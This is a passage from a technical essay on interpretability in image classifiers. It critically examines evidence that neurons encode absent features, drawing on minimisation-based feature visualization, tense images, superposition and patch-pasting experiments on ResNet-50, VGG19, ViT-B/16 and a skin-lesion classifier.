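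The other output also encodes an absence. Red pixels lower it, which Hesse and colleagues find interesting because red is unrelated to the class. A likely explanation is that the network has no biases. Without some inhibition, the "green" output would be zero on every image without green, and could not count as evidence against the class. The other coloured pixels push it below zero, as a negative bias would. If this explanation is right, a least activating patch can show a suppressor that matters only because it happens to be in every image.

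The experiment shows that training can lead a network to encode an absence, but the best of five runs on this task cannot show how often that happens. The task also favours this result, since only the lack of a green pixel distinguishes images of the second class. Still, the network encoded the absence even though it could have solved the task by keeping the output for that class constant and changing only the "green" output.

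### Inhibitory circuits in InceptionV1

Researchers have found the same arrangement of weights in InceptionV1, which learned to classify photographs, a task that nobody designed around an absence. Hesse and colleagues call these findings anecdotal because they concern a few small circuits. But in these circuits researchers can see the negative weights themselves, which most evidence about trained networks does not show.

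The best-studied examples are the curve detectors, which have negative weights on earlier detectors for opposing curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten of them in the layer mixed3b and concentrated on unit 379. Maximising these neurons always produced curves, even when the search rewarded differences between the images. The researchers also sampled photographs from across the range of unit 379's pre-activations:

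| Pre-activation | Typical content |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the synthesised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly rotated |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no curves, or some curves rotated by about 45 degrees |
| Strongly negative | Curves rotated by more than 45 degrees |

The average pre-activation was about −200, and only 11 per cent of cases were above zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a strongly opposing curve ends up with the same value as most images with no curve. To check the pattern, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing the activations. The four groups had clearly different levels of activation.

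On their own, these photographs show only a correlation, but the negative weights make a causal explanation much more likely. However, the weights Olah and colleagues display are often the product of two successive convolutions. Multiplying them ignores the ReLU in between, so a negative value in such a product measures inhibition only approximately.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues further tested their understanding of the curve detectors by rebuilding them. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the main ideas of the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals. This supports their understanding of the circuit as a whole, but does not isolate the contribution of the negative weights.

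The same pattern can excite other neurons in one place and inhibit them in another. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their window and coarse patterns on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines the weights into one of these neurons and reports that most fall into two groups. One group excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right. An activation-maximising image can show that the two sides differ, but if one side is smooth, the image alone does not show whether smoothness excites the neuron there or detail inhibits it.

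Neurons that detect parts of animals can also inhibit each other. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Olah and colleagues report that the two pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons combine the pathways and respond to heads facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A picture of a left-facing head would correctly show what excites a neuron in the left-facing pathway, but not that evidence for a right-facing head inhibits it.

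A neuron can also encode an absence through a positive weight from an earlier neuron that already encodes that absence. This may explain why synthesised images for curve detectors often show short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. A curve detector should respond to one strong line but not to a texture of repeated stripes. In an early layer of InceptionV1, lines inhibit the detectors for edges perpendicular to them. Stripes running alongside the curve could therefore inhibit the detectors for these short lines, and the curve detector would lose the excitation they normally provide.

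This kind of inhibition can only cancel what the teeth detectors contribute. If they add 0.5 to the curve detector's pre-activation, the stripes can remove at most 0.5, whereas a direct negative weight would lower it further as the stripes became stronger. Cammarata and colleagues offer this mechanism as one of several possible explanations for the teeth and do not favour any. If it is correct, the most activating image contains a trace of the encoded absence, but it shows the teeth rather than the stripes.

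## Minimising the activation, and the dispute over what the result means

If the most activating input leaves out whatever suppresses a neuron, the obvious remedy is to search for the least activating input as well. Hesse and colleagues propose this under the name of feature visualization through minimisation. With the usual penalty on unnatural images, the search becomes

x* = argmin over x of [z(x) + R(x)]

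where z(x) is the neuron's pre-activation. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that lowers z.

The made-up car neuron has weights of 1.5 on wheels, 1 on windows and −2 on fur. Minimising its activation removes the wheels and windows and adds fur until the penalty outweighs the gain, which leaves a picture of a large dog. Minimisation can also distinguish two neurons that respond most strongly to the same input. In the table, a and b again measure two concepts on a scale from 0 to 1.

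| Pre-activation | Highest value | Lowest value | Least activating image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − 3b + 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | Only b |
| 2a + 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Any image without a |

If a stands for cars and b for dogs, then for the neuron that dogs suppress, the least activating image shows a dog. For the other neuron, the least activating image is blank once the regulariser has removed everything unnecessary.

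The least activating image is incomplete too, since a picture of a dog does not show that wheels and windows excite the car neuron. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend using minimisation alongside maximisation.

### Why the search uses the pre-activation

After the ReLU, a neuron outputs zero for every input with a negative pre-activation, and it cannot output anything lower. Suppose a search starts from a picture of a car and minimises this output. The first steps weaken the wheels and windows and add some fur. Once the pre-activation falls below zero, the gradient is zero and the search stops. The final image might be a damaged car with a little fur on it. A search that minimised the pre-activation instead would continue until it reached the dog.

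A search through photographs for the lowest activation has the same problem. The curve detector unit 379 in InceptionV1 had a positive pre-activation in only 11 per cent of the sampled cases. After the ReLU, the other 89 per cent all have an activation of zero, so any choice among them is arbitrary.

The smooth GELU function in ViT-B/16 causes a different problem. Its output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 when the pre-activation is about −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the pre-activation falls further. Minimising the output would therefore favour inputs that suppress the neuron mildly over those that suppress it strongly.

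Using the pre-activation does not remove the ReLUs in earlier layers, which can still block the gradient through a dog detector that is inactive on the starting noise. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments on ImageNet networks by searching real photographs. They slide a 48 by 48 pixel window over each photograph in steps of 16 pixels, which gives 144 patches for a 224 by 224 image, and keep the patches with the lowest values.

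### Earlier negative images

Earlier work had already used minimisation. *Feature Visualization* observes that optimisation usually produces one extremely positive example and, with some creativity, a very negative one. To show how a neuron behaves across its whole range, one of its figures places a synthesised negative image alongside the dataset images with the lowest activations and others with slightly negative activations. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and claim a new interpretation rather than a new algorithm. They interpret the negative image as showing concepts whose absence the neuron encodes.

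That interpretation needs a reference point, because every neuron has a least activating image, even the neuron with pre-activation 2a + 0.5, which nothing suppresses. The reference was easy to choose for the hand-built motion detector, because a sequence without motion gives zero. A lowest value of zero therefore meant that nothing in the data suppressed the two-way output. But unit 379 has an average pre-activation of about −200, so a negative value alone is poor evidence that an image suppresses it. One could compare the unit's lowest value with its value for a blank image or with its average over photographs, but the two comparisons may disagree.

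Many cells in the visual cortex fire at an elevated rate even without a preferred stimulus, so physiologists have a more natural reference point. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a network trained to reproduce the responses of cells in the monkey cortex to screen 1.2 million ImageNet images for each cell. It selects the images that should activate the cell most and those that should suppress it furthest below its baseline. The procedure first gives all images the same overall contrast within the cell's receptive field, so that an image cannot rank last just because it is faint. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) suggest that selective excitation and inhibition in the cortex may together allow a population of cells to represent more.

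The least activating images may also show several unrelated concepts. For ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues collected eight least activating patches per channel and hand-picked three that showed a single concept. The full sets for two of the channels contain several concepts. So minimisation is no better than maximisation at reducing a polysemantic neuron to one picture.

### Scoring a class on images of other classes

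Attribution can find suppressors without synthesising an image, but only if they appear in the photograph being analysed. Researchers normally ask which parts of a photograph of an Irish setter raised or lowered the "Irish setter" logit. If the snout of a Sussex spaniel lowers that logit, this method will seldom reveal it, because few photographs of setters contain a spaniel. Hesse and colleagues therefore also measure how parts of photographs from other classes affect the "Irish setter" logit, which they call non-target attribution. The snout in a photograph of a spaniel can then receive a negative score.

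They compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a baseline, such as an image of zeros, into the photograph. A pixel's score is its total change multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel along the way. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline.

For a weighted sum with a baseline of zeros, each score is the weight times the input. On the car with a small dog beside it, the made-up car neuron's scores are 3 for the wheels, 1 for the windows and −2 for the fur. They add up to 2, the rise in the pre-activation from −0.5 to 1.5. On the car alone, the fur's score is zero, although its weight is still −2.

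A negative score is weaker evidence than an intervention. As Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, it is evidence of an encoded absence only if we assume that removing the snout would leave something neutral in its place. The score also depends on the baseline, because a pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline scores zero however much it suppresses the output.

The method also requires more computation. Scoring each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for its own class takes 50,000 attribution maps, while scoring each for all 1,000 classes takes 50 million. In a skin-lesion experiment with only two classes, non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Hesse and colleagues reduced the computation for ImageNet by using minimisation to choose the images. They took the ten patches that least activated each channel in the penultimate layer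 of ResNet-50 and computed attributions only on the photographs that contained them.

The average negative attribution was 178.25 on these photographs and 112.44 on random ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the figure for random photographs is still 63 per cent of the other. Hesse and colleagues attribute this partly to suppressors that random photographs happen to contain and partly to noise in Integrated Gradients. The comparison is also somewhat circular. Because the scores add up to the change in output, images chosen for low activation will tend to have more negative scores even if the method locates the suppressors badly.

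Inserting a known suppressor gives a better check. In the green-pixel network, the negative attribution was zero on images without green and rose to 10.44 when the researchers added a green pixel. In the skin-lesion classifier, it was already 926.55 before they added the coloured patch that suppresses the output, and it rose to 1,469.09 afterwards. The patch clearly has an effect, but most of the 1,469.09 was there without it, and someone who saw only that figure could not tell. Negative attributions in a trained classifier are therefore more useful for comparing images than for interpreting a single image.

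### The objection from the ReLU

Hamblin and colleagues doubt that the least activating image reveals much about what a neuron does. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, so training does not favour weights that produce large negative values. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of the ReLU, which is zero when the pre-activation is negative, so neither an image with a pre-activation of −1 nor one with −100 changes the neuron's weights. Which images produce the lowest pre-activations may therefore be an accident.

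The made-up banana neuron shows why this matters. It has a weight of 2 on yellow curves and −2 on ducks' eyes. Suppose it also has a weight of −5 on brick texture:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Duck's head | 3 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Brick wall | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

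Minimisation finds the brick wall, but nothing in that picture excites the neuron, so the inhibition makes no difference there. The inhibition matters on the duck's head, because without it the neuron would respond to the head as if it were a banana. But the duck's pre-activation is only slightly below that of a blank image, so searching for the highest or lowest values will miss it.

The way training works also limits this objection. An image changes the weight on brick only if both the brick detector and the neuron are active. Apart from its random starting value and any general shrinkage of the weights, the −5 must therefore come from images that activated the neuron, such as bananas in front of a wall. The value of −10 on a bare wall may be an accident, but the weight that produces it probably affected the neuron's output on some training images.

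### When later layers receive the negative value

The objection also depends on what happens to the pre-activation next. In VGG19 and InceptionV1, a ReLU follows directly, so the objection applies in full. In ResNet-50, the network adds the output of a block's last convolution to the values from the shortcut before applying a ReLU. If the shortcut carries 5, a convolution output of −1 gives a sum of 4 and an output of −3 gives 2, so the size of the negative value matters as long as the sum stays positive. Hesse and colleagues take their layer-by-layer measurements before this addition, and they suggest that encoded absences could have a larger effect after it.

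No ReLU follows a logit either, but training still does little to lower a logit that is already very negative. The standard loss lowers a wrong class's logit at a rate proportional to that class's probability. In a network with two classes, if the correct class has a logit of 5 and the wrong one has −2, the wrong class's probability is already below 0.1 per cent, so training hardly lowers its logit any further. The image with the lowest "Irish setter" logit therefore may not show the features that matter most for ruling out that class. A spaniel's snout that lowers the logit from 6 to 4 may be far more important.

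Activation functions that keep the sign of the pre-activation weaken the objection further. A leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of each negative value. With a fraction of 0.01, pre-activations of −1 and −100 become −0.01 and −1, so later layers can distinguish them. Training can also continue to adjust the weights, because the slope for negative values is 0.01 instead of zero. Tanh compresses large negative values much more than moderate ones. It turns −1 into −0.76, −3 into −0.995 and −100 into practically −1.

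However, signed functions make the images harder to interpret. The least activating image may show what the neuron detects, as with the tanh neuron that signals darkness. Hesse and colleagues leave identifying such neurons to future work. They warn that a researcher who gets the sign wrong could misinterpret the model and then adjust it incorrectly.

### Unpredictable images in late layers

Hamblin and colleagues also object that in late layers, unlike in the first, the least activating images seem unrelated to the most activating ones. An experiment with people supported this impression. They could learn to use the images that most excite a first-layer neuron to predict which images most inhibit it, but they could not do this for neurons in later layers.

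It is less clear that this counts against minimisation. If people could always predict the least activating image from the most activating one, as they can predict a negative from a photograph, the least activating image would add no information. An unpredictable image might be an accident of training, or it might show an unsuspected suppressor, as a picture of a dog does for the made-up car neuron.

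Hesse and colleagues also report a semantic relationship between the two sets. In ResNet-50 channels that are important for recognising particular classes, the least activating patches often came from closely related classes. In one channel, the most activating patches came from images of Border collies and the least activating from images of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Learning such contrasts would help a network distinguish ImageNet's many dog breeds.

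This evidence is only suggestive, because Hesse and colleagues chose the displayed patches by hand and did not count how many channels follow the pattern. They did classify the displayed patches with the same ResNet-50, and in each of three channels the network assigned at least one of the least activating patches to a related class. They also selected channels that were important for a class, so the pattern may be less common among late neurons in general. An experiment like Hamblin and colleagues', with participants who can see the class of each patch, would show whether the relationship is regular enough for people to learn.

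### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Hamblin and colleagues propose looking instead at maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time. The duck's head is such an image for the banana neuron. They point out that without its negative weights, a neuron would wrongly activate on its tense images, so inhibition has a clear function for these images.

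Finding tense images requires separating the positive and negative attributions. For each image, the total excitation is the sum of the earlier neurons' positive scores, and the total inhibition is the sum of their negative scores. These are 4 and 0 for the banana, 3 and −4 for the duck's head, and 0 and −10 for the brick wall. Only the duck's head has a large value for both. The pre-activation depends only on the total of the two sums, so an image with an excitation of 50 and an inhibition of −50 has the same pre-activation as a blank one.

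Curve detectors illustrate the difference. A search for a detector's highest pre-activation finds its preferred curve, and a search for its lowest finds opposing curves. But a small circle contains arcs of both kinds, so it may excite and inhibit the detector at once. Its pre-activation could be close to that of a picture without curves, even though the circle causes much more inhibition through the detector's negative weights.

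A similar case occurs in the retina, where some cells respond to moving objects but not to motion caused by the eye's own movements. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, explain that all motion excites the pathway to these cells, but inhibition cancels the excitation when motion coincides across the visual field. The cells are therefore silent during an eye movement because two strong signals cancel, and neither their strongest nor their weakest response would reveal those signals.

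Hamblin and colleagues introduce two kinds of visualization based on this idea. The first separates what excites the neuron from what inhibits it in a single image and visualizes each component. The second, an attribution atlas, is a global map of the ways in which images excite and inhibit the neuron, so it doesn't reduce all inhibition to one extreme image. Ducks, yellow cars and crescent moons might each need to inhibit a neuron for a different reason, but minimisation could return only the one with the most negative value, or another image, such as a brick wall.

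### Cancellation along different paths

The sums of positive and negative attributions depend on the layer used to compute them. Suppose an earlier neuron excites the target through one route, adding 3, and inhibits it through another, subtracting 3. Its attribution is zero, so it adds nothing to either sum. In the layer between that neuron and the target, where the two routes pass through different neurons, the same image gives a positive sum of 3 and a negative sum of −3.

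Liu and colleagues measure such effects along individual paths, which run from the input to the output through one neuron per layer. To calculate a path's contribution, they multiply the slopes along it by the change in its input and accumulate the result between a baseline and the actual image. The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in output. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 10²⁸ in a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, so they designed a search that finds the strongest paths without listing the rest.

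They then studied a neuron in the first hidden layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The neuron was very active on images of 3 but contributed little to the "3" logit. The 16,384 paths from the neuron to this logit were strong but mostly cancelled each other out. Their excitatory and inhibitory totals were similar in size to those for the "9" logit, which the neuron raised considerably, and the "8" logit, which it lowered. Attributions to whole neurons in the next layer missed much of this cancellation.

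Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because its activity and its contribution differed, so the result does not show how common the effect is. But it gives a reason to be careful with an image that does not appear tense, because in a deep network the excitation and inhibition may already have cancelled before reaching the layer being examined.

### Inhibition as a by-product of superposition

A tense image does not always show inhibition that the network needs. Suppose a layer with two neurons and no ReLU has to store three concepts, A, B and C. It can represent them as three directions in a plane, with 120 degrees between each pair:

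A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron that detects A can have weights of 1 and 0 on the two neurons. It then responds as follows:

| Concepts present | Pre-activation | Activation after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Adding B to an image of A halves the activation, so the neuron encodes the absence of B under Hesse and colleagues' definition. But the network does not necessarily use this information. A could be a kind of fish and B a lamp post, and the suppression exists only because three directions cannot fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

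The ReLU makes negative overlaps less harmful than positive ones. If B added 0.5 instead of subtracting it, the neuron would fire on images of B alone. With a negative overlap, the ReLU removes the error whenever A is absent, so the network makes a mistake only when A and B appear together, which does little harm if they seldom do. Training may therefore favour negative overlaps, and accidental suppression could be common in layers that store many concepts.

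The absolute-value networks show this. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network can compute it without negative weights to the output. Irrelevant numbers suppressed an output only when the network had too few hidden neurons. Hamblin and colleagues recognise that interference from superposition produces the same pattern of attributions as a maximally tense image. Their method alone therefore cannot distinguish this interference from inhibition that the network needs, such as the inhibition in the "exclusive or" networks.

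They differ in what happens when the inhibition is removed. Without it, the banana neuron fires on ducks, which is a mistake. In the example with three concepts, removing the inhibition on an image of A and B restores the activation to 1, which is the correct value. To apply this test, a researcher has to know the correct value, which is difficult for a neuron in the middle of an image classifier but easier for a logit, because the photographs have labels. If blocking the effect of spaniel snouts on the "Irish setter" logit made the network confuse the breeds more often, the inhibition would be useful.

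### Pasting suppressors into activating images

One of Hesse and colleagues' experiments bears directly on the dispute, though they do not cite Hamblin and colleagues. They pasted a channel's least activating patches into photographs that strongly activate the channel, and this lowered the average activation more than pasting in random patches did. Each altered photograph is in effect an artificial tense image, since it contains both what excites the channel and what inhibits it. The result is good evidence that the least activating patches can also suppress a channel in pictures that excite it.

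It is less certain that this suppression always affects later layers. For the convolutional networks, Hesse and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions in the image. Some of the averages are negative, so they must include values from before the ReLU. Suppose a channel's pre-activations at four positions are 6, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2. If a patch in the corner lowers the last value to −8, the average falls to 0. But after the ReLU the four values are still 6, 2, 0 and 0, so the next layer's input is unchanged. Separately measuring the positions that had been active would show how much of the fall the ReLU discards.

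The objection has less force against another test, by Hesse and colleagues. In ResNet-50, least activating patches changed the predicted class more often than random patches did, even when the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising. So at least some of this suppression affects the network's predictions.

Neither test shows that the suppression is useful, because accidental overlaps between concepts would also lower activations and might also change predictions. Pasting can also create combinations that rarely occur in photographs. A picture of a Leonberger next to a Border collie is ordinary, but a search for the lowest activation could also return a brick wall for a banana detector. Hamblin and colleagues look at photographs that already contain both the exciting and the suppressing concept, which would show whether the inhibition matters on the images a network normally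 receives.

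## How common encoded absences are in image classifiers, and what they change

Hesse and colleagues show that a network can encode an absence, and claim that image classifiers commonly do. Their main evidence comes from VGG19, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet. They approximated the intervention in their definition by taking photographs that excite a neuron and adding content they suspected would suppress it.

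### Pasting patches into activating photographs

For each neuron in the last layer before the classifying layer, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 validation photographs that activate it most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels, just under 5 per cent of the picture, into a random corner of each and measured the activation again. They did this with the neuron's least activating patches, its most activating patches and random patches. The random patches were a control for the drop in activation that pasting any patch causes.

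| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation by about 10 per cent, while the least activating patches lowered it by 68 per cent. In ResNet-50, the falls were about 11 and 83 per cent.

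Hesse and colleagues also compared random patches with the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas negate, using only channels whose formula contains a NOT. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.53 for random patches and 2.51 for the negated concepts. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 for both.

The next table shows the results of repeating the test on the two convolutional networks with other patch sizes and numbers of photographs. It gives the extra fall, which is the average activation with random patches minus the average with the least activating patches.

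| Patch width | Photographs per channel | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 100 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 48 pixels | 100 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| 64 pixels | 100 | 2.79 | 0.23 |
| 48 pixels | 50 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 48 pixels | 200 | 1.73 | 0.13 |

The extra fall grows roughly in proportion to the patch's area, which quadruples when its side doubles from 32 to 64 pixels. It hardly depends on which photographs are used, although VGG19's average activation before pasting is 3.72 on the top 50 and only 2.25 on the top 200. Both patterns would be expected if the patch lowered the channel only in its own corner, because the reported activation is an average over all positions. They would also fit a negative weight that subtracts a fixed amount at every position whose receptive field includes the patch. The patches clearly lower the channel's average, but these results don't show whether they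 inhibit the neurons that respond to the rest of the photograph.

Hamblin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity when studying unit 379, the curve detector in InceptionV1, by recording only the activation at the centre of its map. Some of the photographs they found contain a preferred curve in one part of the neuron's window and an opposing curve in another. According to the attributions, the preferred curve excites the neuron while the opposing curve inhibits it.

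The result for ViT-B/16 is harder to interpret. This transformer classifies an image from a summary token, a list of numbers that combines information from all the squares. Hesse and colleagues found that pasted patches hardly affected this token, so they used each neuron's lowest activation over the squares instead. This minimum falls if a single square has a low enough value, and even the most activating patches lowered it, from −0.14 to −0.17. The neurons also appear to come from the output of the last layer. After that layer, the network uses only the summary token, so a low value at any square would not affect the prediction.

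### Suppression from layer to layer

Hesse and colleagues repeated the test in earlier layers of ResNet-50, measuring the third block in each of the network's four stages.

| Stage | No patch | Random | Least activating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

They emphasise the ratio between the last two columns, which is more than 3 in the first stage, about 5 in the last, and much closer to 1 in between. They suggest that the absence of simple patterns is already informative in early layers, that the middle layers mainly build features from things that are present, and that the absence of those features then helps the final layers classify.

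The ratio can mislead when the averages are close to zero. The differences between the two columns are 0.05, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.13, so by that measure the first stage shows the least suppression. Differences can also mislead, because activations may be on a larger scale in one stage than in another. Dividing each difference by the normal spread of the channel's activations would make the stages comparable. The last stage stands out by both ratio and difference, but the explanation for the early layers depends on the ratio alone.

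In the first stage, each neuron's window is only a few dozen pixels wide, so a patch in the corner cannot affect a neuron responding to something in the middle of the picture. The fall in the average must come from positions in or next to the corner. It shows that some patterns give these channels low values, but not that those patterns suppress neurons that were active elsewhere.

These readings were also taken before the shortcut's values are added. Hesse and colleagues expect a larger effect after the addition because the shortcut can carry absences encoded in earlier layers, but the effect could also be smaller. For example, if the shortcut added 2 to a channel at every position, a fall from 0.18 to 0.03 would become a fall from 2.18 to 2.03, which is 7 per cent instead of 83.

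If the reported layer names are exact, the readings were also taken before a normalisation step that rescales and shifts each channel. Zero in these readings would then not be the threshold of the next ReLU, and the table would not show which of the changes the ReLU discards. Repeating the measurement after the addition and the ReLU would answer both questions.

### Counting the affected neurons

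Hesse and colleagues also counted the neurons whose activation differed significantly between least activating and random patches. All 512 channels in the last layer of VGG19 met this criterion, as did 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. They conclude that most neurons encode absences and that this is a systematic property of image classifiers.

The criterion is weak because a statistically significant difference can be tiny. It is also easy to meet, because the patches were chosen as the eight that activate a channel least out of 7.2 million (144 from each of 50,000 photographs). These eight will nearly always give lower values than random patches, even if nothing suppresses the channel.

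The made-up neuron has a pre-activation of 2a + 0.5, where a measures cars. Suppose its channel has 20 positions. A photograph full of cars gives 2.5 at all of them, and a pasted patch then determines the value at one.

| Patch pasted | Cars in the patch | Value at that position | Average over 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Random | 0.25 | 1 | 2.425 |
| Least activating | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

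The least activating patch lowers the average further than the random one, because random patches sometimes contain something like a car. A difference of 0.025 over 100 photographs could easily be statistically significant, and the channel would then count as encoding an absence even though no concept suppresses it.

A neutral patch, such as one of uniform colour, would be a better control. Hamblin and colleagues found that uniform crops neither excite nor inhibit the curve detector. If the least activating patch lowered a channel's activation further than a uniform patch did, it would have to contain something that suppresses the channel. Researchers would need to check the colour for each channel, since some channels respond to colour.

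However, missing excitation is unlikely to explain the large average falls in the convolutional networks. If a channel's activation were spread evenly over the photograph, covering 5 per cent of it would reduce the activation by about 5 per cent. Even a patch that disturbed three times its own area would reduce it by only about 15 per cent. The averages fell by 68 and 83 per cent, and with patches of 64 pixels they dropped below zero in both networks. For a typical channel in these two networks, some natural patches therefore push the activation far below what ordinary patches do. These falls are better evidence than the counts that suppression is widespread, because the counts would be the same even if many of the channels were barely affected.

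The counts also do not show whether each channel has its own suppressors. A patch that lowers almost every channel would reveal little about what any one of them encodes. Hamblin and colleagues found a related overlap in InceptionV1. For 20 random neurons in each layer, they collected the images with the most excitation and inhibition combined, then divided the number of different images by the number collected. The result is 1 (200/200) if each neuron has ten images of its own, and 0.05 (10/200) if all 20 neurons share the same ten.

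For most activating images, the result stayed close to 1 at every depth. For images with a lot of excitation and inhibition, it was substantially lower in the deeper layers, so the same images excited and inhibited many neurons. Hamblin and colleagues had predicted this from superposition, because a feature that overlaps with many others interferes with many neurons at once. Pasting one channel's least activating patches into another channel's photographs would show how far the same applies to the patches that Hesse and colleagues used. If the patches lowered the second channel's activation as much as the first's, the suppression would not be specific to what either channel detects.

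### Suppressors from related classes

To explore what the suppression is for, Hesse and colleagues looked at channels that help ResNet-50 recognise a particular class. On photographs of each class, they computed how much every channel in the last convolutional layer raised the logit for that class. They called a channel important if it contributed at least 5 per cent of the total. For each important channel, they then collected the patches that activated it most in photographs of the class, and the patches that activated it least in all the validation photographs.

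Hesse and colleagues present three channels, one of which is excited by Border collies and suppressed by Leonbergers. For the other two, ResNet-50 classified one of the least activating patches as an eft (a young newt) and one as a squirrel monkey. Hesse and colleagues regard these as close relatives of the classes the channels help to recognise, and suggest that such contrasts make recognition more robust. For example, if part of a Border collie's snout is hidden, the network can still be more confident when nothing in the picture suggests a Leonberger.

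Hesse and colleagues picked three of every eight patches by hand, so the examples look more consistent than what the channels respond to. The most activating patches also come only from photographs of the class in question, so they cannot show whether something quite different activates the channel more.

Hesse and colleagues argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence because ImageNet has so many classes. But a coincidence is more likely for dogs than this suggests, because about a tenth of the classes are dog breeds. Eight patches from random classes would include at least one dog 57 per cent of the time and at least three about 4 per cent of the time. Three dogs would be fairly good evidence in a channel chosen beforehand, but anyone who looks through enough dog channels will find some with three dogs among their least activating patches by chance. The newt and the monkey would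 be rarer coincidences, because ImageNet has far fewer amphibian and monkey classes.

### Suppression and changed predictions

A drop in one channel's activation does not necessarily change the network's prediction. To measure the effect, Hesse and colleagues found the penultimate-layer channel that mattered most to the prediction for each validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then pasted the eight patches that activated that channel least along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when they pasted eight random patches in the same places.

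Suppression is only one possible reason for such a change. If the logit for "Border collie" is 6 and the logit for "Leonberger" is 5, the prediction changes if the first falls by 2 or the second rises by 2. A patch with a Leonberger's face may do both.

Earlier work had exploited the second effect in copy/paste attacks, which *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) defines as inserting one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) pasted 50,000 natural images at random places into photographs of another class. For 6.9 per cent of them, the network switched to the intended class at least half of the time. Such attacks tend to be easier between related classes, such as Border collies and Leonbergers.

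The random patches are also an imperfect control for this effect. A channel's eight least activating patches may mostly come from one or two classes and support the same wrong answer, while eight random patches will usually come from eight different classes and support different answers. Eight patches from a single class, chosen without regard to the channel, would be a fairer comparison.

The patches add evidence for other classes, so Hesse and colleagues repeated the test while preventing any neuron's activation from rising above its value on the original photograph. The least activating patches then changed 8.2 per cent of the predictions, and the random patches changed 3.5 per cent.

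| Condition | Least activating | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations can rise and fall | 84% | 8% | 76 points |
| Activations can only fall | 8.2% | 3.5% | 4.7 points |

Most of the effect disappears when neurons cannot become more active. The remaining 4.7 points, about one photograph in 21, are this experiment's best evidence that suppression alone can change a prediction.

The amount of suppression the constraint leaves in place depends on which layers it covers. A Leonberger can inhibit a Border collie channel through a negative weight only if an earlier neuron that detects Leonbergers becomes more active. The earlier detectors could work normally if the constraint covered only the last layer. If it covered every layer, it would also block that increase in activity, and 4.7 points would be too low.

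Hesse and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because they chose the patches for only one channel per photograph. But the test is also extreme, because eight patches of this size can cover 37 per cent of the picture, and they are the strongest suppressors among millions of candidates. A single dog in the background of an ordinary photograph would probably have a much smaller effect.

### Coloured patches in skin-lesion images

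The practical case for looking at absences comes from an experiment on diagnosing skin cancer. In a widely used image collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the photographs of benign lesions happen to show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network trained on these images uses the patches as a sign that a lesion is benign.

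As with the green pixel, a network can use this clue by raising the benign logit or lowering the malignant one when a patch is present. Suppose the benign logit is always 1, while the malignant logit is 2 without a patch and −1 with one. The network then classifies every lesion without a patch as malignant and every lesion with one as benign, although the patch has no effect on the benign logit.

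To control the clue, Hesse and colleagues made it a perfect predictor of the benign class in training. They selected equal numbers of benign and malignant photographs, 1,168 in total for training and 524 for evaluation, and added an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image. They then trained a variant of ResNet-50 whose attributions take little computation. In a separate check, adding the patch to malignant images lowered the average malignant output from −0.06 to −0.73, so the patch suppresses that output.

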